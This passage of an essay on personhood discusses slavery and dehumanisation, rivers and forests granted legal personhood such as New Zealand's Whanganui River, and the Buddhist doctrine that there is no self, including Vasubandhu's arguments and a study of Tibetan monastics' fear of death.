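The historian Vincent Brown (2009) objected in *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery* that other scholars had followed Patterson too closely and mistaken social death, an abstraction, for a description of slaves' lives. He argued that slaveholders aimed at social death and that slaves resisted it. His main example is the *Hudibras*, a ship carrying captives from Africa to America in 1786. When a woman died on board, her fellow captives held a funeral for her. Brown saw this as a political act, since the mourners were deciding who they were to one another and connecting their past with their present.

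In his defence, Patterson can point to what he had already written in 1982. He accepted then that slaves had strong ties to one another, and claimed only that those in power never recognised the ties as legitimate or binding. He had also written about slave resistance in Jamaica in *The Sociology of Slavery* (1967), so he can hardly have thought slaves were passive.

This is a good defence of the theory but not of the name "social death", which suggests that there was only one society on the *Hudibras*. The captives had almost no standing with the crew but a good deal with each other.

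### Property that could commit a crime

Even slaveholders recognised slaves as having some kind of standing. Lovejoy, in *Transformations in Slavery*, writes that slaves were chattel, and that kin groups and religious institutions did not protect them as legal persons. Patterson, however, held that every slaveholding society recognised the slave as a person in law. His evidence was that all of them held slaves responsible for their crimes.

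Roman law priced slaves much as it priced livestock. The Lex Aquilia, a statute of the third century BC, made anyone who wrongfully killed another man's slave or cow pay the owner the slave's or animal's highest value in the past year. But Romans also expected slaves to report a murder plot. In AD 61 a slave killed Pedanius Secundus, the prefect of the city. The historian Tacitus says that Pedanius may have agreed on a price for the man's freedom and then gone back on it. By custom, every slave who lived under the same roof had to die, and Pedanius had 400. A crowd protested, but the Senate had all 400 executed after the jurist Cassius argued that the killer could not have got past all the others unnoticed, and that slaves who feared for their own lives would give warning next time.

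In 1859 a federal court in Virginia tried an enslaved woman named Amy for stealing a letter from the mail. The statute punished any "person" who did this, and the defence argued that a slave was not a person. US Chief Justice Roger Taney, who two years earlier had written the *Dred Scott* decision denying that Black Americans could be citizens, rejected the argument. He ruled that a slave was both property, in which the owner had rights, and a person, who had to obey the law.

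These courts gave slaves duties but hardly any claims, and took it for granted that slaves had minds. Cassius's argument works only if slaves can notice a killer, understand a threat and decide to speak. Perhaps the senators did not think that all 400 were guilty and only wanted to frighten other slaves, but they would still have been assuming that those slaves could understand the warning. So a society can exclude people from personhood while recognizing that they have minds.

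### Whether slaveholders thought slaves were human

Some slaveholders said that slaves were not human. In 1680 the clergyman Morgan Godwyn reported that English defenders of slavery had told him Africans looked somewhat like men but were not men. Godwyn thought this was absurd, because slaveholders put some slaves in charge of others, and nobody would make a cow an overseer.

In *Real Dehumanization*, the philosopher David Livingstone Smith (2025) thinks that slave owners could have believed the people they enslaved were both human and not human. People automatically see anyone with a human appearance as human, but they also defer to experts about what things really are. Someone who hears from a physicist that a chair is mostly empty space will believe it, although the chair still looks solid. Similarly, if an authority says that some group only looks human, people may accept this while still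 seeing its members as human. Smith compares the effect to a werewolf, which is more disturbing than a wolf because it is also a man. He thinks that holding these contradictory beliefs helps people overcome their inhibitions against violence.

Smith uses "less than human" to mean having less intrinsic value, which is compatible with having a formidable mind. He points out that the Nazis, for example, believed that Jews were conspiring to rule the world. He also accepts that slavery can exist without dehumanising attitudes.

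Smith relies on testimony from both perpetrators and victims. He cites the historian Mia Bay, who found from interviews with former slaves in the United States that their highest praise for an owner was often that he had recognised them as humans, not animals. Former slaves knew firsthand how owners had treated them, but their testimony is weaker evidence of what the owners believed, because someone can treat people like animals without believing that they are animals.

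Kate Manne's *Humanism* (2016) criticises the idea that people would find it hard to be cruel if they recognised their common humanity. People punish one another for being traitors, rivals or insolent subordinates, and only a human being can be any of these. Humiliation also needs a victim who understands it. Manne remarks that there is no point in reminding a rat that it is a rat. In a later paper on misogyny, Manne traces much cruelty to the belief that certain women have done wrong, to privileged men's sense of entitlement, and to the feeling that women who threaten such men do not matter. A planter who whipped a runaway would fit this account because he was punishing disobedience.

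The psychologist Harriet Over makes a similar case from propaganda in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2019). A 1939 Nazi tract called Jews parasites and worms, but also swindlers and thieves, which only humans can be. Smith can answer that his theory predicts this mixture, but almost any combination of insults would fit the theory, so it is hard to test against propaganda. Over also observes that people care devotedly for babies and pets without considering them rational or refined.

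### Surveys and experiments

Psychologists have often measured dehumanisation by asking whether people attribute fewer human traits to outsiders. Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021), in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*, suspected that the usual lists contained too many pleasant traits. They had 30 people rate how far 60 traits, such as "generous" and "corrupt", distinguish humans from other species, robots and angels. The raters associated both pleasant and unpleasant traits with humans. In seven online experiments on political opponents, immigrants and criminals, people attributed the pleasant human traits more to their own group and the unpleasant ones more to the other group. This suggests that earlier studies had partly measured dislike. It doesn't rule out Smith's theory, which is not about traits.

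In *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) directly asked 3,773 Americans, Russians, Ukrainians, Israelis, Palestinians, and Indian Hindus and Muslims how human they considered other groups to be. Americans rated Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists and paedophiles, and everyone else rated the other side in a conflict. One question used the familiar picture of an ape-like ancestor turning by stages into an upright man, with a scale from 0 ("not at all human") to 100 ("fully human").

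In every sample, people who rated the group as less human were more likely to support violence against it, even after the researchers allowed for hatred, disgust and other forms of dislike. A separate experiment on 753 Americans used an exercise known to reduce dehumanisation and suggested that dehumanisation can help cause support for violence.

The researchers also asked people who had given a rating of 70 or less whether they meant it literally. (A programming error left out the Palestinians.) Of the 1,180 people asked, 59 per cent said they did and 41 per cent said they were expressing some other attitude. Among people with similar ratings and similar levels of dislike, those who meant it literally supported violence more, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale.

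These results are evidence that such statements are not always just insults. But the literal group made up only about a fifth of the people surveyed outside the Palestinian sample, and they were judging enemies and criminals, not people whose labour they owned. The literal answer was also ambiguous, because it said that the others were truly less than human "in some sense". Phillips, in *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human*, distinguishes seeing someone as less than fully human biologically from seeing them as lacking a deep commitment to good values. An American who thinks that terrorists have no conscience could have chosen the literal answer while still expecting a terrorist to understand the charges at his trial.

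## Rivers and forests as legal persons

Since 2006, legislatures and courts in several countries have given legal rights to rivers, forests and a lagoon, without needing to decide whether any of these has a mind. This is nearly the reverse of how American law treated the enslaved woman Amy, whom it held to a person's duties but gave hardly any of a person's rights.

### What a legal person is

The corporation is the most familiar non-human legal person. A company can own a factory, sign contracts, sue a supplier and owe tax, and it keeps its property and debts after its founders die.

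Lawyers usually define a legal person as anything that holds, or can hold, legal rights or duties. In *Legal Personhood* (2023), the Finnish legal theorist Visa Kurki argues that this all-or-nothing definition fits some cases badly. Slaves in the American South could appeal against criminal convictions, which looks like a right, yet lawyers class them as non-persons. Kurki prefers to treat legal personhood as a bundle of separable rights and duties. An entity can hold a few of these without being a legal person, but counts as one if it holds many.

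Part of the bundle is passive, meaning it requires no ability to act. A newborn baby has legal protection for its life and liberty, can own property, cannot be owned, and can sue through a representative if somebody injures it. The active part includes making one's own contracts and answering for one's crimes. Amy had one piece of the active part, criminal liability, but lacked most of the passive part. In medieval England an outlaw lost his rights but nobody could own him, so in Kurki's scheme he was neither a person nor a thing.

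Kurki admits that the theory, unlike the usual definition, draws no sharp line between persons and non-persons. But it is more useful for examining rivers, because a lawyer learns little from "the river is a legal person" until she knows which parts of the bundle the river holds.

### Stone's argument for trees

*Should Trees Have Standing?* (Stone, 1972), by an American law professor, began the modern debate by proposing legal rights for forests, oceans, rivers and the natural environment as a whole. Stone explained that trees with rights could still be cut down in some cases, just as states still execute some people even though humans have rights.

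Stone argued that a thing holds legal rights only if it meets three conditions, none of which a stream met: someone must be able to sue in its name, the court must consider injury to the thing itself, and any remedy must benefit it.

Suppose a factory's pollution costs each of 100 landowners downstream $100 a year. Together they lose $10,000, but none of them loses enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If a few sue anyway, the court weighs their losses against the factory's costs and ignores the harm to fish and turtles. If they win, the money goes to them. If the pollution does $10,000 of damage to the stream each year but the landowners who sued lost only $3,000, it may be cheaper for the factory to pay them and keep polluting. The landowners can also agree, for a price, not to enforce the court's order.

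Stone proposed that courts appoint a guardian for the stream, as they do for an adult who can no longer manage his own affairs.

Stone also pointed out that the law had gradually extended rights to children, women and Black Americans, and that each extension had seemed unthinkable beforehand. But women and Black Americans could say what they wanted and had been demanding rights. Corporations are a closer precedent because they too can speak only through lawyers, although a company's directors can tell its lawyer what to ask for, while a stream's guardian has to work it out. Stone thought this manageable, since he was surer of when his lawn needed water than a government lawyer could be of when the United States needed to appeal a case. A river's guardian might face harder decisions than that, such as choosing between native eels and introduced trout.

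Justice William O. Douglas cited Stone's article that same year, according to USC Gould, Stone's law school. He was dissenting from a 4–3 Supreme Court decision that the Sierra Club had no standing to challenge a planned Disney resort in the California mountains.

### The Whanganui River

Stone was looking for a better way to stop pollution, but the Whanganui iwi, a Māori people of New Zealand's North Island, wanted recognition of their relationship with the Whanganui River. They regard the river as an ancestor and have a saying, "I am the River and the River is me." According to the NZ Herald, they had sought this recognition since the 1870s.

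From the mid-1880s the Crown removed the iwi's eel and lamprey weirs so that steamboats could pass, and courts convicted iwi members who tried to protect the weirs. In 1903 parliament declared that the beds of navigable rivers had always belonged to the Crown. Later the government diverted the river's headwaters into a hydroelectric scheme without consulting the iwi.

The iwi fought over the river in court from 1938 to 1962. They were trying to defend an ancestor, but English law offered no way to claim a river as a whole, so they had to claim title to the riverbed. Several rulings found that they had held the bed by custom in 1840, the year of the Treaty of Waitangi between Māori chiefs and the Crown. In 1962, however, the Court of Appeal held that ownership of the bed had passed with the blocks of land along the banks.

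Parliament admitted most of this history in the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, which also contains the Crown's apology. The Act makes the river a legal person named Te Awa Tupua, an "indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, with "all its physical and metaphysical elements". The sections that define Te Awa Tupua do not use the word "ancestor". According to Kelly (2020), no river anywhere in the world had been made a legal person before.

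Two people speak for the Whanganui River through a single office, Te Pou Tupua, which must act in the river's interests. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, the government nominates the other, and the two sides jointly appoint both. The office represents neither the government nor the iwi (Whanganui Chronicle, 2017). *First Te Pou Tupua appointed* (Finlayson and Albert, 2017) named Dame Tariana Turia and Turama Hawira as the first holders. A separate strategy group has up to 17 members, including one appointed by the power company Genesis Energy and others who represent tourism and farming.

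The settlement also provided $80 million in financial redress, $30 million for a fund to improve the river's health and $1 million to set up the legal framework.

In terms of Kurki's bundle, the river has some pieces and lacks others:

- **Property.** It owns the parts of its bed that the Crown used to own, and nobody may sell or mortgage them. It does not own its water or its fish, and other people still own parts of the bed.
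- **Legal action.** Te Pou Tupua can act in the river's name and take part in official proceedings that affect it.
- **Consent.** Someone who wants to use the bed may need the consent of Te Pou Tupua. Someone who wants to dam the river or divert its water does not.
- **Liability.** Te Pou Tupua is responsible for the river's liabilities, with exceptions for land that came from the Crown.

The Act also preserved existing permits and the existing rights of state-owned and partly state-owned companies, so it did not end the diversion of the headwaters. Officials whose decisions affect the river must take its new status into account, but only in ways consistent with the purposes of the laws they are applying.

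Parliament called the river indivisible but dealt separately with its bed, water and fish. Its general definition of the river includes connected lakes, while the definition it used for transferring the bed excludes them. The iwi's relationship is with the whole river, so the legal person and the ancestor have slightly different boundaries.

### Te Urewera and Taranaki Maunga

New Zealand had already tried something similar with a forest. *Whanganui Personhood* (2017) describes Te Urewera, an 821-square-mile former national park, as the homeland and "living ancestor" of the Tūhoe people. The Tūhoe wanted it back, but in 2010 the prime minister ruled out giving them ownership. The Te Urewera Act of 2014 made the forest a legal entity that holds title to itself, which allowed the Tūhoe and the government to settle without either of them owning it. A board acts for the forest, and the Tūhoe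 now appoint six of the nine members.

In January 2025 parliament extended the approach to Taranaki Maunga, a volcano the Crown confiscated in 1865. The mountain and its neighbouring peaks became a legal person called Te Kāhui Tupua. The local iwi together choose four people to speak for it, and the government chooses another four. The land is still a national park, and the public can still climb the mountain.

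These settlements also affect later ones. The *Ngā Hapū o Te Iwi o Whanganui Claims Settlement Bill*, which would settle other claims in the region, has a clause for land that may include parts of the riverbed belonging to Te Awa Tupua.

### Other routes to the same status

New Zealand's legal persons came out of negotiations between the Crown and particular peoples. Elsewhere the status has come from voters, judges and petitioners, who acted for various reasons.

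Ecuador's voters approved a constitution in 2008 that gives rights to nature, or Pacha Mama, the Andean earth mother. These rights include respect for nature's existence and for the regeneration of its life cycles, and anyone may ask the authorities to enforce them. Kurki distinguishes this approach, which creates special rights for nature, from New Zealand's, which gives a particular river the ordinary rights of a legal person. In 2021 Ecuador's Constitutional Court applied the constitution to Los Cedros, a cloud forest where the state had allowed mining exploration. The judges held that human beings must adapt to natural processes and banned mining in the forest.

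Colombia's Constitutional Court ruled in 2016 that the Atrato River had rights. Illegal gold miners had polluted it with mercury, and the Black and Indigenous communities along its banks had asked for protection. The court relied on "biocultural rights", which, as Handler (2024) explains, link the rights of nature with those of human populations. The judges were therefore protecting the relationship between the river and these communities, and did not have to decide what rights the river would have if nobody lived beside it.

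On 20 March 2017, the day the Te Awa Tupua Act received royal assent, the High Court of Uttarakhand in northern India declared the Ganges and the Yamuna to be legal persons. Indian law already treated Hindu idols as legal persons that can own property and sue through human managers, so the judges had a local precedent. They appointed state officials to act as the rivers' parents. The state government appealed, partly because it was unclear who would have to pay if a flood killed people. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling that July.

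In 2022, Spain's parliament made the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon in the south-east, a legal person for reasons unrelated to religion or kinship. Fertiliser from farms had drained into the lagoon, masses of dead fish had washed up on its shores in 2019 and 2021, and more than 600,000 people had signed a petition.

| Entity | Who conferred the status | On what ground | Who speaks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
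| Te Urewera, 2014 | New Zealand's parliament | Settlement with the Tūhoe | A board with a Tūhoe majority | Title to itself |
| Whanganui River, 2017 | New Zealand's parliament | Treaty breaches and the iwi's customs | Two people in one office | Part of its bed, a fund and a voice in decisions |
| Taranaki Maunga, 2025 | New Zealand's parliament | Settlement with eight iwi | Four iwi and four government appointees | Title to the park land |
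| Nature in Ecuador, 2008 | Voters | Nature's own worth, as Pacha Mama | Anyone | At Los Cedros, a ban on mining |
| Atrato River, 2016 | Colombia's Constitutional Court | Biocultural rights | A ministry and community guardians | Orders to clean up the river and stop illegal mining |
| Ganges and Yamuna, 2017 | High Court of Uttarakhand | Pollution and the rivers' sacredness to Hindus | State officials | None, since the ruling is suspended |
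| Mar Menor, 2022 | Spain's parliament, after a petition | Ecological damage | Official committees, but anyone may sue | Court orders to stop damage and restore the lagoon |

### How many laws, and with what effect

The first such law was much more modest than Ecuador's. In 2006 the borough council of Tamaqua, Pennsylvania, was trying to keep sewage sludge out of an old mining pit, and the Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund (CELDF) helped it adopt an ordinance that made ecosystems "persons" for the enforcement of civil rights. Whole Community News' *CELDF releases 1st ‘State of Rights of Nature Report’* (2026) reports that more than 60 local governments and tribal nations in the United States and more than 35 countries now recognise the rights of nature "in some way".

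A tally of measures that grant legal rights to nature can include some that courts have since struck down, and a country can be counted because of a single town or ruling. Voters in Toledo, Ohio, gave Lake Erie a bill of rights in 2019, and a federal judge struck it down a year later. Florida's legislature banned local laws of this kind in 2020.

The way laws are classified also inflates the numbers. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *New Zealand Legislation* page lists the Whanganui Act under "Rights of Nature" and describes the river as having "fundamental rights". The Act gives Te Awa Tupua the rights of a legal person, which every company in New Zealand also has.

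In *Rights of Nature*, Boot (2026) finds that appeals to the rights of nature have typically failed in court. Boot opposes the whole approach, so he has reason to stress its failures, but CELDF's leaders are also worried. In their first annual report, published in 2026, they warn of "co-optation" and of powerful opponents who want to make the movement ineffective.

Los Cedros is the strongest evidence on the other side, since the court cancelled permits the state had already granted. On the Atrato, illegal mining continued after the judgment. In August 2026 environmental groups welcomed a 20-article bill in Colombia's congress, which they hope will turn the country's river rulings into a national system for protecting and governing rivers (International Rivers' *Environmental and Social Organizations Welcome the Introduction of Colombia’s River Rights Bill*). Their support for the bill suggests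 that the rulings have not yet produced such a system.

Other measures are too recent to judge. The Waccamaw people of South Carolina approved a resolution recognising nature's inherent rights on 7 August 2026, according to Intercontinental Cry's *Waccamaw Peoples recognize rights of nature, seek greater say in conservation*. In Spain, the trial of two farming companies over damage to the Mar Menor lagoon opened in Murcia on 20 May 2026 (analyse & kritik's *Eine Lagune setzt sich ins Recht*). A conviction would not prove that the lagoon's legal personality was decisive, because a state can also prosecute polluters of a lagoon that is not a legal person.

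### Legal persons and kin

In *Rights of Nature, Legal Personality, and Indigenous Philosophies* (2020), the political theorist Mihnea Tănăsescu compares Ecuador with Te Urewera and argues that Indigenous peoples have mostly used rights of nature as a strategy. He doubts that these laws show Western law coming to accept Indigenous beliefs about nature, as many supporters think. In his view, legal personality does not translate Indigenous peoples' ideas and may even come to severely constrain their politics.

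The Whanganui settlement gives him some support. Kin have obligations to each other, and in the *Whanganui River Deed of Settlement* (2014), the Crown and the iwi describe the river's values as a natural law that binds the people to the river and the river to the people. Te Awa Tupua also has duties under the Act, but they are those of a legal person, such as a landowner, and a court would not extend them to feeding the river's descendants. Two human beings carry out these duties on the river's behalf.

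The iwi's negotiators knew this. Gerrard Albert, who led them, said in 2017 that his people had always considered the river an ancestor and had fought to find an approximation of this in law. The legal scholars James Morris and Jacinta Ruru had earlier argued that legal personality, though a Western device, suits the Māori view that rivers have life forces of their own. The Crown acknowledges in the Act that the iwi made a "significant compromise". Tănăsescu's criticism is therefore a good reply to outsiders who take the Act as a statement of Māori belief, but a weaker one to its negotiators.

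The two sides may still have come to share some belief about the river, but they did not have to agree about its mind or spirit. Members of parliament could vote for "metaphysical elements" out of respect for the iwi, or to end a long dispute. Kurki notes that a state can protect a mountain by making it a legal person or by creating a separate body to manage it, and that the two might work in much the same way. The Australian state of Victoria created a separate body for its rivers, and nobody takes that agency as evidence of what Victorians believe about water. Boot holds that rivers are not the kind of thing that can have rights, and a New Zealand judge could privately agree with him and still apply the Act.

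The Act does match the iwi's view on standing. Under both, harm to the river counts in itself, even if no landowner has lost money. Harm to Stone's polluted stream did not count in this way. This shared position has practical consequences, and people can reach it from very different starting points, as the Spanish petitioners did without claiming the lagoon as a relative.

A river can lose its legal personhood and still be a goddess or an ancestor to the people who revere it. When India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling that had made the Ganges a legal person, Hindus went on worshipping the river as a goddess. New Zealand's parliament could repeal the Te Awa Tupua Act, which made the Whanganui River a legal person, but the river would still be an ancestor to Whanganui Māori.

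## The Buddhist doctrine that there is no self

Buddhist philosophers hold that what people call a person is a series of short-lived bodily and mental events, each causing later ones, and that nothing owns these events or lasts through them all. The law treats the Whanganui in a similar way, as one river although its water is always changing.

"Self" here translates the Sanskrit word *ātman*. Das (2023) explains in *Vasubandhu on the First Person* that most philosophers in classical South Asia took a self to be the thing that "I" stands for, which persists through time, has experiences and controls actions. The word therefore means more than an awareness of being distinct from others. Buddhists agreed that people have experiences and say "I", but denied that such a self is a basic constituent of the world.

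### The five aggregates and the chariot

Buddhists sort the events that make up a person into five kinds, which they call aggregates:

- the physical, meaning the body and its senses
- feelings, such as pleasure and pain
- ideas, or the labels the mind puts on things
- dispositions, such as intentions and habits
- consciousness

The best-known argument that there is no self comes from *The Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue that an unknown author wrote around the beginning of the Common Era. According to Access to Insight's *Milindapañha*, scholars are fairly confident that Milinda was Menander, a Greek king of Bactria.

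The king asks a monk his name. The monk replies that people call him Nāgasena, but that this is only a convenient label and doesn't refer to any permanent individual. The king objects, asking who, then, wears the robes that people give to monks, who meditates, and whether killing Nāgasena would not be murder. He then asks whether Nāgasena is his hair, his kidneys or his brain, one of the five aggregates, all of them together, or something outside them. The monk says no each time, and the king concludes that "Nāgasena is a mere empty sound".

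Nāgasena asks how the king travelled there, and the king says he came in a chariot. Nāgasena then asks whether the chariot is the pole, the axle or the wheels, all the parts together, or something besides them. The king has to say no to each question. He explains that people use the word "chariot" because the pole, axle, wheels and other parts are there. Nāgasena says the same is true of his own name.

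The comparison shows that people can use a name correctly even if it doesn't stand for anything besides the parts. It doesn't show that human beings are only their parts, since someone who believes in souls could accept everything Nāgasena says about chariots and reply that people, unlike chariots, have something more. The comparison also leaves the king's question about murder unanswered.

### Vasubandhu's search for a self

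Vasubandhu, an Indian monk of the fourth or fifth century, gave a more general argument in the last chapter of his *Commentary on the Treasury of the Abhidharma*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vasubandhu*, he argued that we know what is real either by perceiving it or by inferring it from what we perceive. He held that we perceive sights, sounds, smells, tastes, textures, mental objects and the mind itself, but find no lasting owner among them.

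Vasubandhu also held that we cannot infer the existence of a self, because nothing we observe requires one. By contrast, we can infer the power of sight, although nobody perceives it. Blind people fail to see what others can see in the same place, so seeing must require a sense that they lack.

Das points out that Vasubandhu's argument, as he states it, relies on the premise that whatever exists can be known. In a more cautious version, the claim is only that we have no reason to believe in something we can neither perceive nor infer. The argument also needs the unstated premise that a series of aggregates can do everything people credit to a self. Vasubandhu's Hindu opponents denied this, because they thought memory and action required somebody who remembers and acts.

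Vasubandhu answered by describing memory and action without mentioning an owner. A person remembers an experience because present aggregates result from the past ones that had it. In an action, a recollection causes interest, which leads to consideration, effort, a surge of energy, and then the deed. "So what does the self do here?" he asked, adding that if a self controls the mind, it is strange that people find it so hard to concentrate. This is a fair point against a self with complete control, but his opponents believed that the self had to struggle to harness the mind, so they expected concentration to be hard.

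### Two kinds of truth

Buddhists can accept that there are only aggregates and still truly say that Nāgasena is a person, because they distinguish conventional truth from ultimate truth. Das explains that, for Vasubandhu, pots and water exist only conventionally. If someone smashes a pot, nobody can look at the pieces and correctly think "that is a pot". If someone mentally removes the colour, wetness and other qualities of water, nothing remains to think of as water. Ultimate things, such as a patch of colour or a moment of pain, can't be broken down in either way.

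Vasubandhu classed persons with heaps and streams, which exist conventionally. But he insisted that someone who says "the pot exists" is telling the truth, because the statement is useful and indirectly reflects how the ultimate things are arranged. In the same way, it is true that Nāgasena is a monk and false that he is a king, though neither monks nor kings are among the world's basic constituents.

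This makes persons composite in Buddhism too, but in a different way from the dividuals of India and Melanesia. A woman in Hagen is made of what her relatives have put into her. In the Buddhist account, a person's aggregates mostly come from earlier aggregates in the same series, and Vasubandhu would also break the relatives down into aggregates.

### The school that said persons are real

One Buddhist group that disagreed was the Pudgalavāda, or Personalists, named after *pudgala*, a word for "person". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pudgalavada Buddhist Philosophy*, their largest branch had about a quarter of India's Buddhist monks in the seventh century, when the Chinese pilgrim Xuanzang travelled there.

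The Personalists held that a person is real but is neither the same as the aggregates nor different from them. They compared the person to a fire, which is not the same as its fuel but can't burn without it. They could also cite a text in which the Buddha calls the aggregates a burden and the person its bearer. Their opponents found this text hard to explain away.

They also made an ethical argument. Smashing a clay ox kills nothing, so if a living ox is also just an arrangement of parts, destroying it should be no worse. Vasubandhu could reply that the living ox's series contains pain and the clay ox's does not. This explains why it is wrong to hurt an ox better than it explains why it would be wrong to kill one painlessly.

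According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vasubandhu's main answer is to ask what it means for a person to "depend on" the aggregates. The idea of milk depends on a certain look, smell and taste, but there is no milk apart from these. If the person depends on the aggregates in this way, "person" is just a name for them. If the aggregates instead cause the person to exist, the person must change whenever they do, and so can't explain how someone stays the same over time. Vasubandhu also rejected the claim that the relation between the person and the aggregates can't be described. He argued that if people can perceive something without being able to say what it is, perception is no longer a reliable source of knowledge.

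This is a strong argument for anyone who accepts that everything real is a momentary cause or effect and that everything else is a concept. The Personalists thought the person was an exception to this division. It is hard to judge how well they defended the exception, because nearly all their writings are lost and much of what survives about them comes from their opponents.

### How karma and promises can bind

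King Milinda's question about murder is the hardest for the doctrine. Buddhists believe that, through karma, good and bad deeds have consequences for the doer, often in a later life. If the doer lasts only a moment, those consequences seem to fall on someone else.

Vasubandhu replied that a deed starts a causal series that eventually produces its result. "I" is a convenient name for the whole series, so it is correct to say that I suffer for what I did. He compared the apparent self to a line of ants that looks like a brown stripe on the ground.

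Causation alone can't be enough, though. A teacher's words affect her pupils for years, but nobody thinks her bad karma should fall on them. The reply needs a closer causal connection, such as the one that gives a person memories and habits. This connection is easy to find within one life but harder to find between lives, since few people remember an earlier one. The Personalists thought causal links between lives were too weak to justify the Buddha's statements that he had been a particular person in a previous life. Many ordinary believers also want more than a causal link. Spiro's Burmese villagers, for example, hoped to be reborn as themselves.

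Promises raise another problem, because a person who makes one seems to commit a future self. *Vows Without a Self* (Berryman, Chadha and Nichols, 2023) reports that Buddhist monks commit to 227 rules and nuns to 311. *Promising Across Lives to Save Non-Existent Beings* (Harris, 2018) discusses an even larger commitment, the bodhisattva's vow to stay in the cycle of rebirth for endless lives to help others.

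Vasubandhu thought that a vow works by changing the dispositions of the person who takes it, so that the thought of the vow arises whenever he is tempted to break it. Berryman and colleagues likewise argue that vows can shape behaviour without anyone having to represent a persisting self. They add that many monastic rules exist to keep the community in harmony. Monks gather every fortnight to recite the rules and confess their offences, so everyone knows what is forbidden and what the penalties are.

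These accounts explain how a vow can make a later monk behave well, but they don't by themselves explain why he would be wrong to break it. One answer is that the community holds the whole series of events to the vow, much as the law holds a company to its debts after its founders have died. On this view, something can have a duty even if no part of it stays the same.

### Tibetan monastics and the fear of death

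Buddhist teachings say that people fear death because they wrongly believe in a lasting self, and that losing this belief also makes them more generous. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) tested both predictions in *Death and the Self*. They questioned Tibetan monastics from two monasteries in India, lay Tibetans in northern India, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus from around Varanasi, and Christian and non-religious Americans. They also asked 30 senior Tibetan scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer some of the questions.

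Three measures concerned the self. Participants rated how similar they would be in a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). They rated their belief in an unchanging core self from 1 to 7. They also ticked the reasons that applied to them on a list of reasons not to fear death. One reason listed was that no self stays the same over time.

The researchers measured fear with a 31-item questionnaire about dying in a year's time. Four items dealt with the destruction of the self or personality.

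To measure generosity, the researchers asked participants to imagine having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more months. If they did not take it, it would go to a stranger with the same illness. Participants made this choice ten times, as the stranger's gain rose from a month or less to more than five years. The last column of the table shows how many kept the medicine every time.

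| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Core self (1–7) | Ticked "no self" | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Always kept the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | – |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | – |
| Hindus | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
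| Non-religious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |
| Scholars' ideal Buddhist | – | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 | – |

The monastics rejected a lasting self more firmly than any other group. All 60 who answered the question about similarity rated their similarity to themselves in five years as zero. Yet the 300 who completed the fear questionnaire were much more afraid of losing the self than any other group, and most of the 240 who answered the medicine question would not give up six months of their own life to give a stranger five more years. Lay Buddhists did not answer the medicine question, so it is unclear from those answers whether the result is specific to monastics.

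The claim in the paper's abstract that the monastics feared death more than any other group holds only for the four items about losing the self. On the whole questionnaire, their scores were about the same as those of most other groups.

Nichols and colleagues doubt that the result was a fluke, because the monastics came from two separate monasteries and the two tests gave similar results. They suggest that the monastics sincerely hold the doctrine but still feel that they are the same person from day to day, because they remember their past and imagine their future as their own. Their training may have weakened only the belief that a self continues into the next life. They would then feel that death ends the only self they have. Buddhist philosophers distinguish between a belief in the self that comes from philosophy, which argument can remove, and an inborn belief, which only long meditation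 can remove, and none of the participants were long-term meditators.

This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it. The monastics may instead have thought that a monk would do more good with the extra months, or they may have been more honest than the others about what they would do. *Death and Happiness*, an ethnographic study of Tibetan Buddhist practice, reports that Tibetans fear death because they understand it intimately.

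The questionnaire's scale may also have confused the monastics. It ran from 1 for "totally correct" to 7 for "totally incorrect", the opposite direction from the questions about a core self, and the researchers reversed the scores afterwards. If the monastics misread it, their real average would be about 2.3, almost the same as the scholars' ideal. Nothing in the study shows that they did, and a misreading could not explain their answers about the medicine.

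No one appears to have repeated the study. Later research has looked at experienced meditators instead. *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* reports signs of death acceptance in the brain responses of people who practise insight meditation. Mattiussi and Tressoldi interviewed 45 long-term meditators, and 29 per cent of them saw death as a natural process to accept without fear. But 40 per cent thought consciousness survives the body, so the interviews are a poor test of whether giving up the self removes fear.

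The monastics' answers show that people can reject the idea of a lasting self in a questionnaire and still be very concerned about their own survival. This gap between belief and intuition also appears outside Buddhism.

### Who is left to blame and help

Interpreters disagree about whether the doctrine means that persons exist but consist entirely of aggregates, or that only aggregates exist and nobody is a person. In *Eliminating Selves and Persons* (2021), Monima Chadha defends the second reading and argues that it would require people to reconsider praise, blame, compensation and moral responsibility.

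Jay Garfield, who took part in the Tibetan study, disagrees with Chadha in a review of Chadha's book *Selfless Minds* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Chadha relies on Vasubandhu's attack on the Personalists. Garfield replies that Vasubandhu was attacking the idea of a person who exists independently of convention, so the attack does not apply to the conventional person. Vasubandhu's own words support Garfield. He wrote that he did not reject a self if the word is only a figurative name for the aggregates, and he held that conventional statements are true. Other Buddhists, such as Nāgārjuna, denied that the self can be reduced to the aggregates, so Chadha's reading may fit parts of the tradition better than it fits Vasubandhu.

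In *Buddhist No-Self Reductionism, Moral Address, and the Metaphysics of Moral Practice*, Fletcher (2023) criticizes even the milder reading, arguing that Buddhists who reduce persons to aggregates can't have sincere ethical intentions towards persons and so may not qualify as members of the moral community. But King Milinda could sincerely intend to travel by chariot after learning that a chariot is only its parts. Similarly, someone who knows that a friend is a series of events can still intend to help that friend.

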